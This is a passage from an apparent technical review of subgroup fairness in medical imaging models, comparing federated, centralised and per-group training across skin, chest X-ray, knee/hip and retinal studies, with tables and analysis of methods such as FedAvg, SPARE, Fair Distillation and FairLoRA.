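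Most of the gaps are also small enough to be due to chance. If a centre's 400 validation images were half from men and half from women, and a model were 70% accurate for both, the measured gap would still average about 0.04. Only the increase at centre 3, from 0.060 under centralised training to 0.130, clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The test therefore suggests that a badly converged federated model can be both less accurate and less fair, but it is not good evidence that a well-trained one would be.

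### Fairness rules applied at each site

All the comparisons so far, apart from the smile-detection study, concern ordinary training that takes no account of fairness. Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, ask a different question: if developers require a model to be fair, does it matter whether they apply the requirement at each site or to the pooled data? They measure unfairness by SPD and compare three procedures:

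- **Ensemble.** Each site trains a model with a limit on its own SPD, and the final classifier averages the models' outputs.
- **Locally constrained FedAvg.** The sites train one model for overall accuracy, with a limit on SPD at each site.
- **Centralised fair training.** One model trains on the pooled data, with a limit on the overall SPD.

The proofs apply to a very simple setting with two groups, two outcomes, one continuous feature and the same amount of data at every site. The probability of a positive outcome rises with the feature in the same way at every site and in both groups. The classifier takes each person's group as an input, and the data are unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

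Zeng and colleagues first prove that the ensemble's SPD can have a minimum above zero, however strict the local limits are. This is because each model is fair only on its own site's data, but the ensemble applies it to everyone. The two-site version of the result assumes that both sites have the same share of each group, but that unconstrained training favours one group at the first site and the other at the second. It also assumes that, when the local limits are tight, the ensemble still favours the same group as unconstrained training on the pooled data. In one of their examples, the SPD can't go below about 0.21.

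Under similar conditions, locally constrained FedAvg can reach a lower SPD than the ensemble, because when all sites have the same share of each group, a model with no gap at any site also has no gap overall.

When the shares differ, this no longer holds, as in the earlier scanner example. Zeng and colleagues prove that for some data distributions with unequal shares, locally constrained FedAvg can't reach an SPD of zero, while centralised fair training can. They note that this isn't true for all distributions. They use the result to motivate FedFB, an algorithm that adjusts the weight of each group during federated training.

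This analysis does not show that ordinary FedAvg is less fair than ordinary centralised training. The disadvantage comes entirely from applying the fairness limit site by site, and the analysis leaves out client drift because it assumes that FedAvg solves its constrained problem exactly. *AFed* (2025) similarly argues, with fewer restrictions on the data, that removing bias on one site's data may not remove it overall, and that the possible error depends on how much that site's data differ from the data of all sites combined. In *pFedFair* (2025), a stronger fairness penalty on a single model shared by all sites pulled its predictions towards those for the majority group, which increased errors at sites where that group was not the majority.

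Zeng and colleagues' experiments only partly match the predicted order. They used one synthetic and three real datasets, none of them medical images. Centralised fair training had the lowest SPD of the three procedures on all four, but the ensemble had a lower average SPD than locally constrained FedAvg on three. On the Adult census data, for example, the ensemble's average SPD was 0.034 and FedAvg's was 0.123. The theorem concerns the lowest SPD each procedure could reach under particular conditions, so these results do not contradict it, but they show that the theoretical order is a poor guide to which procedure will be fairer on a given dataset.

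## Comparing federated with centralised training across imaging types

Few studies outside skin imaging train both a federated and a centralised model and then compare results across patient groups. In one that does, on hip and knee X-rays, FedAvg performed worse for the worst-off group than centralised training did, even where the gap between groups narrowed. Studies of chest X-rays and eye images mostly leave out either the centralised model or the results for each subgroup.

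### Outlining bones in hip and knee X-rays

Alam, Littlefield and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, trained segmentation networks to outline the bones and joint spaces in X-rays. An error here is a misplaced outline rather than a wrong diagnosis, and it could affect the fit of an implant. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and expert outlines divided by the total area they cover together. The subgroup gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average IoU among groups defined by race and sex.

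The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection, with one image from each of 761 hip patients and 707 knee patients. For federated training, the researchers divided the images by the five clinics that had taken them. The clinics had very different patients. At one, 157 of the 213 hip patients were Black, and at another only 5 of 129. With ordinary training, the results were:

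| Task | Model | Mean IoU | Subgroup gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip | Centralised | 0.9201 | 0.0067 |
| Hip | FedAvg | 0.8976 | 0.0093 |
| Knee | Centralised | 0.9241 | 0.0093 |
| Knee | FedAvg | 0.9118 | 0.0086 |

Alam and colleagues do not report each group's IoU, but the overall mean and the gap between the best and worst groups limit how high or low the worst group's could be. The mean over all patients must lie between those two groups' averages, so the worst group's IoU can't be above the mean, or below it by more than the gap. For knees, it was therefore at least 0.9241 − 0.0093 = 0.9148 with the centralised model and at most 0.9118 with FedAvg. It was at least 0.003 lower with FedAvg even though the gap narrowed, so this is a case of levelling down. For hips, the worst group's IoU was at least 0.016 lower with FedAvg.

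The same reasoning applies to the skin images from four medical centres that Chang and Shokri used. At every centre, the lower of the two accuracies for male and female patients was worse under FedAvg than under centralised training.

It is less clear that federated training caused the losses in the X-ray study. FedProx, which keeps each site's model close to the shared one, did better than centralised training on both tasks. Its IoU was 0.9456 for hips and 0.9616 for knees, with gaps of 0.0020 and 0.0019. Another variant, FedIoU, weights each clinic by its model's IoU on its own data instead of by its number of patients. If those local scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.95, every clinic would get between 18% and 22% of the weight, compared with 15% to 28% under FedAvg. Such a modest change seems unlikely to have raised the hip IoU from 0.898 to 0.957 by itself, so differences in tuning or chance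 variation between training runs may have contributed. The study's significance tests can't show whether they did, because they compare two trained models on the same patients and don't measure how much results vary with retraining.

Some of the other gaps look too small for a test set of this size. The researchers also tried a training schedule that starts with a demographically balanced fifth of the data, then adds easier images before harder ones. With this schedule, the gap was 0.0004 for the centralised hip model and 0.0008 for the FedAvg model. The hip test set had only about 152 patients, including about 19 Black men. Even if patients' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.01, chance alone would typically create a gap of 0.001 or more. In two places, different federated methods also have identical figures in every column, which is probably a copying error.

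The study also trained a separate model for each combination of race and sex. These models' mean IoU was 0.659 for hips and 0.874 for knees, much lower than the centralised model's, and the gaps between groups were wider. The hip model for Black men had only about 66 training images, and the study did not include a control with matched data volume.

### What pooling does to chest X-ray gaps

Pooling data from several hospitals may change a gap even without federated training. Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*, trained separate models on three public chest X-ray collections and a fourth on all three together. They trained each model with five random seeds and measured the difference in true positive rate between the best- and worst-served groups, averaged over the findings that the model could report:

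| Training and test data | Images | Sex gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray8 (NIH) | 112,120 | 0.190 | 0.413 |
| CheXpert | 223,648 | 0.062 | 0.270 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 371,858 | 0.072 | 0.245 |
| All three | 707,626 | 0.045 | 0.215 |

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that combining sources might reduce bias. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) overstates this result by saying that it halved the gaps, which is roughly true only in comparison with the NIH model. The pooled model's sex gap was 27% smaller than the CheXpert model's and 38% smaller than the MIMIC-CXR model's, and its age gap was 20% and 12% smaller, respectively. The 2026 paper also credits the diversity of the patients rather than the number of images. The original experiment can't separate the two, because the pooled data were both more varied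 and more plentiful.

Even the smaller reductions are uncertain, because the three single-source models each predicted 14 findings, while the pooled model predicted only the eight that the collections shared. This distorts the AUC comparison. The published averages are 0.859 for the pooled model and 0.834 for the MIMIC-CXR model, but over the eight shared findings both average 0.858. The average gaps could be misleading for the same reason.

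The models were also tested on different patients. Each test set was a tenth of the model's own collection, about 71,000 images for the pooled model and 11,000 for the NIH model. Chance inflates gaps more in a small test set. The NIH model's age gap for emphysema was 1.00, meaning it found practically every case in one age band and practically none in another, but patients over 80 supplied only 1% of the NIH images, or roughly 110 in the test set. Some of the improvement from pooling may therefore be a reduction in noise.

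The study suggests that gaps between patient groups persist after pooling. The pooled model had a sex gap of 0.105 for pneumonia and an age gap of 0.444 for X-rays with no finding.

### "Centralized" models that saw only one site's data

*FairMed-FL* (2025) appears to compare federated and centralised training directly, using two public chest X-ray collections partitioned by sex and age. The federated models had smaller differences between groups than the models the paper called "centralized", and they performed better both overall and for the worst-served groups.

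However, according to the abstract, the researchers trained a separate "centralized" model on each client's data. The abstract mentions no model trained on all the images together. The result therefore supports joining a federation over training alone, as Fan and colleagues' comparison with the model for younger men did, but it is not evidence that federated training is fairer than pooling. If each client held only one sex or one age band, its own model would also have had no training images from the other groups and would have been easy to outperform.

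*Federated learning for fair autism spectrum disorder screening across age-heterogeneous populations* similarly uses "centralised" for a model trained only on adults. That model lost 14.2% in accuracy when tested on children, while the federated model lost 7.6%. The paper attributes the federated model's advantage to its more varied data, but a model trained on pooled data would have had that variety too.

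Other studies compare federated methods only with each other. The baselines in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (2025), whose data include NIH chest X-rays, are FedAvg and two versions of a fairness method for federated training.

### Chest X-rays with different patient mixes at each site

One reason to expect wider gaps from federated training is that each site's model drifts towards its own patients. Pandl, Leiser and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning*, tested whether the mix of patients at each site matters. They used the same three chest X-ray collections as *CheXclusion* and divided each into two simulated hospitals, making six in all. Then they ran FedAvg with four mixes of men and women:

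- the collection's original proportions at both hospitals
- half women and half men at both
- 75% women at one hospital and 75% men at the other
- only women at one and only men at the other.

They repeated the experiment with the youngest and oldest 30% of patients instead of women and men. The hospitals in each experiment all had the same number of images, and they ran each version 40 times with different seeds. They measured the gap as the difference in AUC on a common test set.

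Overall AUC was about 81.6% for every mix of sexes and 81.2% for almost every mix of ages. All the models did better on women than on men and better on younger patients than on older ones, with a much larger gap for age. The age gap did not change significantly, even when each hospital had only young or only old patients. The sex gap was smaller when each hospital had only women or only men than with the 75% mix, and did not differ significantly from the gap with the even mix.

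The sex gap was also smaller with the original proportions than with the even split. A likely reason is that all three collections have more men than women, so the model had fewer women to learn from and its advantage for women shrank. The other three versions had equal numbers of women and men overall, so comparing them isolates the effect of how patients were distributed across hospitals.

This is good evidence that separating patient groups between sites need not widen a gap. Each hospital in the sex experiment made 875 updates between averages, which gave the sites plenty of opportunity to drift. But the design may have helped the drift to cancel out. Pandl and colleagues estimated each hospital's contribution to the gap by comparing combinations of hospitals with and without it, and found that hospitals with patients of only one sex shifted the gap in that sex's favour. In a real federation,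 the largest hospital might treat mostly younger patients, with no equally large hospital to balance it.

The researchers did not train a centralised model, so the remaining gap could have been larger or smaller than the one pooling the data would have produced. They also measured only AUC, which was higher for women. In *CheXclusion*, women more often had the lower true positive rate. This difference could come from the choice of threshold or from the different models.

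### Eye images at three simulated sites

Li and colleagues built the FairFedMed dataset to study subgroup gaps in federated learning. The larger part has images from 16,681 patients of Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a US hospital, of whom 49% had glaucoma. Each patient has a flat image of the retina and a three-dimensional scan of its layers. The researchers divided the patients among three simulated sites of similar size, with somewhat different mixes of race, sex, language and ethnicity.

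The study compared six federated methods but reported no centralised model. The table gives the AUC on flat retinal images for two of the methods at the second and third sites. PromptFL leaves the image network unchanged and trains only a text prompt, stored as numbers, that specifies what the model should detect.

| Site | Method | Asian patients | Black patients | White patients | Highest minus lowest |
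|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | FedAvg | 81.5% | 78.6% | 71.9% | 9.6 points |
| Second | PromptFL | 76.3% | 70.1% | 73.1% | 6.2 points |
| Third | FedAvg | 78.7% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 7.5 points |
| Third | PromptFL | 72.5% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 2.5 points |

White patients supplied 77% of the data, but FedAvg had its lowest AUC for them. On the three-dimensional scans, FedAvg did worst on Black patients instead (71.5% and 72.6% at the same two sites) and best on Asian patients (83.0% and 81.2%). A group's share of the training data was therefore a poor guide to how well the model worked for it.

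PromptFL had a narrower gap at both sites, but for different reasons. At the second site, its AUC was 8.5 points lower for Black patients, 5.2 points lower for Asian patients and only slightly higher for White patients. At the third site, the lowest group's AUC rose slightly, from 71.2% to 72.5%. Whether federated or centralised training does better could easily depend on which federated method a study picks.

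The threshold-based results need more caution. FedAvg has the same two EODs for race, 23.5 and 19.4 points, on the flat images and the three-dimensional scans, which suggests that someone copied them from one table to the other.

Some groups are also very small. Hispanic patients make up 3.7% of the dataset, or about 40 test patients per site if they are evenly spread. At the same two sites, FedAvg's AUC on flat images was 62.7% and 62.1% for Hispanic patients, compared with 78.2% and 73.1% for other patients. With about 40 Hispanic patients, half of them with glaucoma, the 95% margin on their AUC is about 17 points. The gap is large enough to deserve a follow-up, but neither site's result is conclusive.

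The study compares federated with site-only training once, for its own method, FairLoRA, which gives each patient group some parameters of its own. On 2D images grouped by race, federated training improved the overall AUC, ES-AUC and the groups' AUCs by an average of 1 to 3%. This suggests that collaboration can help without making the model worse for any group, but the result may not apply to FedAvg, which has no group-specific parameters.

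The second part of FairFedMed has 10,000 chest X-rays each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which serve as two real sites. Li and colleagues sampled them so that 40.5% of the images at each site showed disease, which rules out different disease rates between the sites as a cause of any gap. But they reported neither FedAvg nor centralised results for these images.

### Equal results on average, with no subgroup figures

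Some studies compare federated, centralised and site-only models but report results only by hospital. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect iron deficiency from routine blood counts. They used 54,446 samples from 25 English blood donation centres and simulated the federation on existing data. Their federated method, FedMAP, combines shared learning with adaptation to each centre.

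The average AUC was 0.872 for both FedMAP and the centralised model, compared with 0.845 for the site-only models. FedMAP improved the result at 24 of the 25 centres and reduced the standard deviation between centres from 0.029 to 0.020. The gap between the lowest and highest regional medians also narrowed while both rose, the lowest from 0.759 to 0.844 and the highest from 0.876 to 0.909.

The results contain no figures by sex, age or ethnicity, so they do not show whether the model works equally well for different patients. A comparison by sex would have been particularly useful because iron deficiency is much more common in women than in men.

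The same is true of a chest X-ray study with data from three countries. Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026), in *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*, adapted BiomedCLIP, a network already trained on 15 million biomedical images and captions. They left the original network fixed and trained small additions to it, which made up about 0.25% of the parameters. The table gives the average AUC for five findings on each collection's test images:

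| Model | NIH (US) | CheXpert (US) | VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | PadChest (Spain) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each collection's own model | 0.771 | 0.636 | 0.831 | 0.887 | 0.781 |
| FedAvg | 0.771 | 0.732 | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.802 |
| Centralised | 0.790 | 0.685 | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.812 |

Performance varied less between collections with FedAvg than with centralised training. FedAvg did better on CheXpert, the collection with the lowest performance, but worse on the other three. A model trained only on PadChest would also have performed better on that collection. According to Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues (2025) in *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis*, hospitals with more representative data may similarly lose performance when they join a very mixed federation.

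Differences in training setup confound the comparison between FedAvg and centralised training. The centralised model made three passes through the data and the federated model made five. The federated model also gave every collection equal weight, although CheXpert supplied half the pooled training images. Equal weighting may have helped, because the model trained on CheXpert alone did worse than the unadapted network even on CheXpert's own test images (0.636 against 0.652). When the researchers merged four finished models in a single step, equal weights gave a mean AUC of 0.781 and weighting by collection size gave 0.743. They used only one seed throughout.

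Small differences in the set-up can change which method performs better. In *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, a federated model estimated age from brain MRI scans with an average error 0.94 years smaller than the centralised model's. In earlier experiments, where the two methods had different training and validation splits, the centralised model had performed better.

Such a study could also report subgroup results. *FairFML* (2024) compared local, federated and centralised models for predicting outcomes after cardiac arrest, using patient records from simulated sites that differed in race or age. FedAvg, a standard federated method, was only occasionally fairer than the centralised model, on certain measures and at certain sites.

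### The imaging studies side by side

The last two columns compare collaborative with centralised training unless the entry names another comparison. "Inferred" means the result follows from the published averages and gaps.

| Study | Images | Partition | Models trained | Subgroup gap | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Skin lesions | Four simulated sites, each with one combination of sex and age | Swarm, centralised, one site-only | Narrower in recall for sex and age | Worse |
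| Chang and Shokri | Skin lesions | Four medical centres | FedAvg, centralised, site-only | Wider for sex at all four centres | Worse (inferred) |
| Alam and colleagues, hips | X-rays, segmentation | Five clinics | Federated, centralised, per-subgroup | Wider with FedAvg, narrower with FedProx | Worse with FedAvg (inferred) |
| Alam and colleagues, knees | X-rays, segmentation | Five clinics | Federated, centralised, per-subgroup | Slightly narrower with FedAvg, much narrower with FedProx | Worse with FedAvg (inferred) |
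| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Three collections | Single-source, centralised | Pooled against single-source: narrower, but on different findings and patients | Not reported |
| *FairMed-FL* | Chest X-rays | Two collections, split by sex and age | Federated, models trained on each client's data | Against site-only: narrower | Against site-only: better |
| Pandl and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Six simulated sites with varying mixes of sex or age | FedAvg | More separation between sites: no change for age, no steady trend for sex | Not reported |
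| Li and colleagues | Retinal images | Three simulated sites | Six federated methods, site-only for FairLoRA | FairLoRA against site-only: ES-AUC higher | FairLoRA against site-only: group AUCs higher on average |
| Poudel and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Four collections | Federated, centralised, site-only | Not reported | Not reported |

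## When to train a separate model for each patient group

In Alam and colleagues' X-ray study, separate models for each combination of race and sex did much worse than one model trained on everyone. Separate models can still be worth training if a disease looks different enough in different groups and each group has enough images. But in the imaging studies so far, fully separate models have at best roughly matched a shared one. Models that share most of what they learn across groups and adapt part of it to each group have done better.

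### Fit against sample size

A model trained on one subgroup fits that subgroup more closely but learns from fewer patients. This trade-off is easiest to see when estimating a single number. Suppose researchers want to estimate the average of a measurement in a minority group that makes up 100 of their 1,000 patients. The measurement has a variance of 1 in both the minority and the majority, and the two groups' true averages differ by $\delta$.

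If the researchers use only the minority patients, the expected squared error is 1/100 = 0.01. If they average all 1,000 patients, chance contributes only 0.001, but 90% of the patients come from the other group, which shifts the estimate by $0.9\delta$. The total error is then $0.81\delta^2 + 0.001$. The separate estimate is better when

$$0.81\delta^2 + 0.001 > 0.01, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta > 0.105.$$

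| True difference $\delta$ | Error, pooled | Error, separate | Error, best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.0100 | 0.0027 |
| 0.105 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 |
| 0.3 | 0.0739 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 |

The last column shows the error of a weighted average of the two groups' averages, using the best possible weight for each $\delta$. Near the break-even point, this error is little more than half that of either extreme.

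For groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ patients that differ by $\delta$, separate models have lower error than a pooled model when $\delta^2 > 1/n_1 + 1/n_2$. The condition is the same for both groups, but the choice affects the minority's error much more. When $\delta = 0.3$, pooling raises the majority's error only from 0.0011 to 0.0019.

The threshold falls as the data grow. With ten times as many patients in each group, it would be 0.033 instead of 0.105. Collaboration between hospitals therefore makes separate models more practical.

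In practice, nobody knows $\delta$. At the break-even point, a standard significance test would detect the difference only about one time in six, so a non-significant difference between groups is a poor reason to pool them. Training both kinds of model and comparing them on held-out patients is a better way to decide.

### What shared image features change

An image network has millions of parameters to estimate, and most of them are useful for every group. The early layers typically detect edges and textures, which are much the same in men and women. Separate models each have to learn these features from fewer images, with no benefit.

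The final layer, which turns features into a diagnosis, is much smaller than the rest of the network. In *Fair Distillation*, the shared network has about 11 million parameters and each group's final layer has about 500. A small group may therefore have enough images to train its own final layer but not a whole network.

As Jones and Glocker showed with their formula, a shared network may also adapt to each group without being explicitly trained to. Separate models should therefore help most when the groups need different rules and the image does not reveal which group the patient belongs to.

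### Decoupled classifiers

Computer scientists call per-subgroup models decoupled classifiers. In *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example of why they can help, in which a positive value of one feature always means disease in one group and health in the other. A single linear classifier has to give that feature the same weight in both groups, so it can't be more than 50% accurate in both, even if each patient's group is also an input. A separate linear classifier for each group would classify every patient correctly.

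They define the cost of coupling as the largest loss that sharing one classifier can cause, over all possible data distributions $D$:

$$\max_D \left[\min_{c} L_D(c) - \min_{c_1,\dots,c_K} L_D(c_1,\dots,c_K)\right].$$

Here $c$ is a single classifier for all groups, $c_1$ to $c_K$ are separate classifiers for the $K$ groups, and $L_D$ is the average loss. In the worst case, using a single classifier instead of separate ones increases the average loss by at least 1/4 for linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size. The increase is zero for decision trees of unlimited size, because a tree can branch on the patient's group. These worst-case results don't establish how much sharing a classifier increases the loss on real images.

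Developers first train several candidate classifiers for each group, each of which flags a different number of patients. They then choose the combination with the lowest joint loss, which can include a penalty for gaps between groups. Dwork and colleagues tested this method on 47 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. Performance improved on many of the datasets and fell on far fewer.

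In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) argue that medicine should use separate classifiers only if they benefit each group. They set two conditions. Here, $R_z(h)$ is the error rate of classifier $h$ on future patients from group $z$, $h_z$ is that group's own classifier, and $h_0$ is a pooled classifier that ignores group membership.

- **Rationality:** $R_z(h_z) \le R_z(h_0)$ for every group. No group does worse than it would under the pooled classifier.
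- **Envy-freeness:** $R_z(h_z) \le R_z(h_{z'})$ for every pair of groups. No group would do better with another group's classifier.

Rationality means that no group has a higher error rate with its own model than with the pooled model. This is the "no group worse off" test from *Positive-Sum Fairness*, applied to error rates. If both conditions hold, most patients in each group have no reason to hide or misreport their group.

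In one example, the features predict the outcome in opposite directions for two groups, and the first group is slightly larger. A pooled classifier is wrong for 33% of the first group and 67% of the second. Forcing equal accuracy raises the first group's error rate to 50% and lowers the second's to 50%. Separate classifiers are wrong for only 33% of each group.

With limited data, separate classifiers can break both conditions. Ustun and colleagues prove that both hold with probability at least $1-p$ if every group has at least

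$$n_z \ge \frac{64\ln|H| + 4\ln(2|Z|^2/p)}{\hat\epsilon_z^{\,2}}$$

training examples. $|H|$ is the number of classifiers that training could choose from, $|Z|$ is the number of groups, and $\hat\epsilon_z$ is the smallest advantage, on the training data, of a group's own classifier over the alternatives. This advantage must be positive. With two groups, 1,000 possible classifiers, an advantage of 5 points and $p = 0.05$, the formula asks for about 185,000 patients per group. Smaller numbers may be enough, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is too demanding to guide work with image networks, which have far more than 1,000 possible settings. Their own procedure also compares the classifiers on held-out data, which is a more practical check.

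### Small groups, uncertain labels and race

The number of groups grows quickly when patient attributes are combined. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories make 40 groups, which leaves an average of 250 images per group in a collection of 10,000. Dwork and colleagues admit that it is unclear which intersections to consider or how far to subdivide.

Ustun and colleagues therefore split patients only where it helps. Their algorithm starts with one classifier for everyone and divides the patients by one attribute at a time, as in a decision tree. At each step it chooses the split least likely to break the two conditions, and it later discards versions that fail on held-out patients. It might end with separate classifiers for young men and old men but only one for all women. It still checks young and old women separately, so that harm to either age group isn't missed when results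 for women overall are good.

It can also be unclear which group's model to use, for example when a hospital has not recorded a patient's race or the patient identifies with two categories. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) instead trains a group classifier that assigns each case to one of several models. The paper measures the share of cases for which the chosen model does no worse than the pooled model or any of the others. The learned groups may not match sex or race, so a hospital would still have to check results by demographic group.

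A more basic objection is that patients should not get a different diagnostic model because of their race. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions prohibit using different classification methods for different demographic groups in certain tasks, such as hiring, and that a badly chosen joint loss could allow decoupling to be used for discrimination. Ustun and colleagues answer that medicine has different aims from hiring or sentencing. If separate models diagnose every group more accurately, withholding them for the sake of equal treatment leaves patients worse off.

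Test results can justify a separate model for a patient group only if the labels are reliable. Suppose doctors have missed a disease more often in Black patients. A model trained only on Black patients would learn to classify those missed cases as healthy, and test labels from the same doctors would not reveal the problem. Race is also less directly related to what an image shows than skin tone is in a photograph of a rash. Race-specific models therefore need stronger evidence than models for an age band or skin tone, including test labels that don't depend on the original diagnoses.

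### Fully separate models on real images

Early tests of separate models in medical imaging were mostly about outlining body parts. Littlefield, Plate and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Unbiased Image Segmentation*, trained networks to outline the bones in 403 knee X-rays, 70% of which they used for training. The table gives the average IoU, the overlap with an expert's outline:

| Group | Patients in the dataset | One model for everyone | Separate models |
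|---|---|---|---|
| White | 193 | 0.833 | 0.797 |
| Black | 210 | 0.834 | 0.801 |
| Men | 162 | 0.836 | 0.742 |
| Women | 241 | 0.813 | 0.793 |

Every group did worse with its own model. Men, the smallest group, lost the most, and the sex gap grew from 0.023 in men's favour to 0.051 in women's. The men's model had only about 113 training images, compared with 282 for the shared model, so too little data is the likely reason. Littlefield and colleagues did not have a control matched for data volume, which could have confirmed this. Knee bones probably also look much the same in every group, which would leave little to gain from training separate models.

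In the same study, filling every training batch with a balanced mix of groups almost eliminated the sex gap, but by levelling down, with IoU falling to 0.714 for men and 0.716 for women.

In 2021, Puyol-Antón and colleagues investigated bias from unbalanced data in outlining the heart on MRI scans. One of their approaches was to train a separate model for each demographic group on only that group's images. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, applied the same approach to diagnosis and tested each model on its own group. They used two collections of skin images, ISIC 2019 (25,331 images in eight categories) and Fitzpatrick-17k (16,577 images of 114 conditions). The table gives F1 for two standard image networks. The last column is for SPARE, their own method.

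| Images and network | Group | One model for everyone | Separate models | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, ResNet-18 | Younger | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| | Older | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, ResNet-18 | Light skin | 0.449 | 0.453 | 0.488 |
| | Dark skin | 0.490 | 0.492 | 0.517 |
| ISIC 2019, VGG-11 | Younger | 0.687 | 0.688 | 0.724 |
| | Older | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.789 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, VGG-11 | Light skin | 0.422 | 0.430 | 0.469 |
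| | Dark skin | 0.476 | 0.474 | 0.492 |

Training fully separate models changed F1 by between −0.004 and +0.008. These figures are averages of three runs with no measure of spread, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. For these datasets, the benefit of fitting each group more closely seems to have been roughly cancelled out by having less data to train each model.

In another experiment by Xu, Duan and colleagues, a model trained only on light skin was more accurate for patients with dark skin than a model trained only on dark skin. They think the larger number of light-skin images outweighed the mismatch in skin tone. Accuracy for patients with light skin was highest when the model was trained on types 1 to 4 of a six-point skin scale, on which they counted types 1 to 3 as light. It was 2.1% higher than with all six types. The difference was statistically significant,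 but they mention no correction for picking the best of several training sets.

### Borrowing images from other groups

SPARE trains a model for each group on everyone's images but gives more weight to those most useful for that group. To train the dark-skin model, for example, it works as follows:

1. Train one network to diagnose disease in dark-skin images and another to tell dark skin from light.
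2. For each image, find the smallest change that would alter the diagnosis. Call its size $d_c$. A small value means a borderline case, which has more to teach the model.
3. Find the smallest change that would make the second network classify the image as dark skin. Call its size $d_g$, and set it to zero if the network already does so.
4. Give the image a weight of $e^{-d}$, where $d = \alpha d_c + (1-\alpha)d_g$ and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5.
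5. Train the dark-skin model on all the images with these weights.

An image with $d_c = 0.2$ and $d_g = 0.6$ would have a weight of $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.67. This weighting resembles the blended estimate in the first example, except that every image gets its own weight.

SPARE improved F1 over the shared model in all eight rows of the table, by 0.016 to 0.047. Similarity to the group mattered more than borderline status. With ResNet-18, weights based only on similarity gave about 60% of the improvement, and weights based only on borderline status gave less than half. The F1 gap between groups did not always narrow. On ISIC 2019 with ResNet-18, it was 0.015 with the shared model and 0.016 with SPARE, because both groups gained about equally.

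The researchers also varied how much of the network the groups shared. Giving each group only its own final layer raised F1 on ISIC 2019 from 0.743 to 0.756 for younger patients and from 0.758 to 0.774 for older ones. Separating about half the layers raised F1 to 0.771 and 0.785, and separating all of them gave the full SPARE result. More separation helped here because each model could still learn from the other group's images.

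SPARE has been tested with only two groups at a time, and the researchers consider it infeasible to train a separate model for every intersection of groups. They matched each patient with the correct group's model, so the results don't include errors from choosing the wrong one.

### One teacher per group

*Fair Distillation* uses separate training as an intermediate step towards a single model. It first trains a shared network on all patients, with extra weight on difficult images and on groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern. It then freezes this network and trains a new final layer, called a teacher, for each group. Finally, it trains one more final layer, the student, mainly to imitate the teacher for each patient's group. The student works for all patients and doesn't need their group as an input.

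These are the AUCs by sex for skin lesions (HAM10000) and glaucoma (PAPILA). CutMix creates extra training images by pasting part of one image into another.

| Model | Skin, women | Skin, men | Glaucoma, women | Glaucoma, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.883 | 0.896 | 0.845 | 0.827 |
| Ordinary training with CutMix | 0.879 | 0.916 | 0.971 | 0.821 |
| Shared network, before teachers | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.919 |
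| Women's teacher | 0.959 | 0.930 | 0.952 | 0.890 |
| Men's teacher | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| Student | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.986 |

Each sex had a higher AUC with its own teacher than with the other sex's teacher or the shared network, so both of Ustun and colleagues' conditions hold here if we measure them by AUC instead of error rate. They would not both hold against every pooled model, because women in the glaucoma data had the highest AUC with a pooled model that used ordinary training plus CutMix.

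The paper concludes that the teachers reduce fairness, but it measures the gap between the sexes by testing each teacher on both. If each teacher assessed only its own group, the gap on skin lesions would be 0.0075, compared with 0.0285 when the women's teacher assesses everyone.

Some of the improvement also had little to do with group-specific training. On skin lesions, the men's teacher raised women's AUC from 0.928 to 0.948, about two thirds of the gain from the women's teacher. Retraining the final layer may have helped regardless of which patients' data it used. The table has no confidence intervals, so small differences between the teachers and the student are uncertain.

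Across 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, the student's AUC for the worst-served group averaged 0.905, compared with 0.882 for the next-best fairness method and 0.808 for ordinary training. A single model for all groups can therefore benefit from group-specific training, at least when the groups share most of their network.

### FairLoRA: a few parameters for each group

FairLoRA, Li and colleagues' method, brings this kind of partial separation into federated learning. It starts from CLIP, a network already trained on pictures and their captions, and leaves the original parameters $W_0$ fixed. For a patient in group $g$, a layer uses

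$$W_g = W_0 + U S_g V.$$

All groups share $U$ and $V$, whose singular vectors define a small number of directions in which the layer can change. The singular values in $S_g$ set how strongly the layer changes in each direction for group $g$. With 12 directions, a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 18,432 shared numbers in $U$ and $V$ but only 12 in $S_g$ for each group.

In each round, the server sends the current values to the participating sites. An image from a Black patient, for instance, updates $U$, $V$ and the singular values for Black patients, and leaves those for other groups unchanged. The server then averages the results from the sites:

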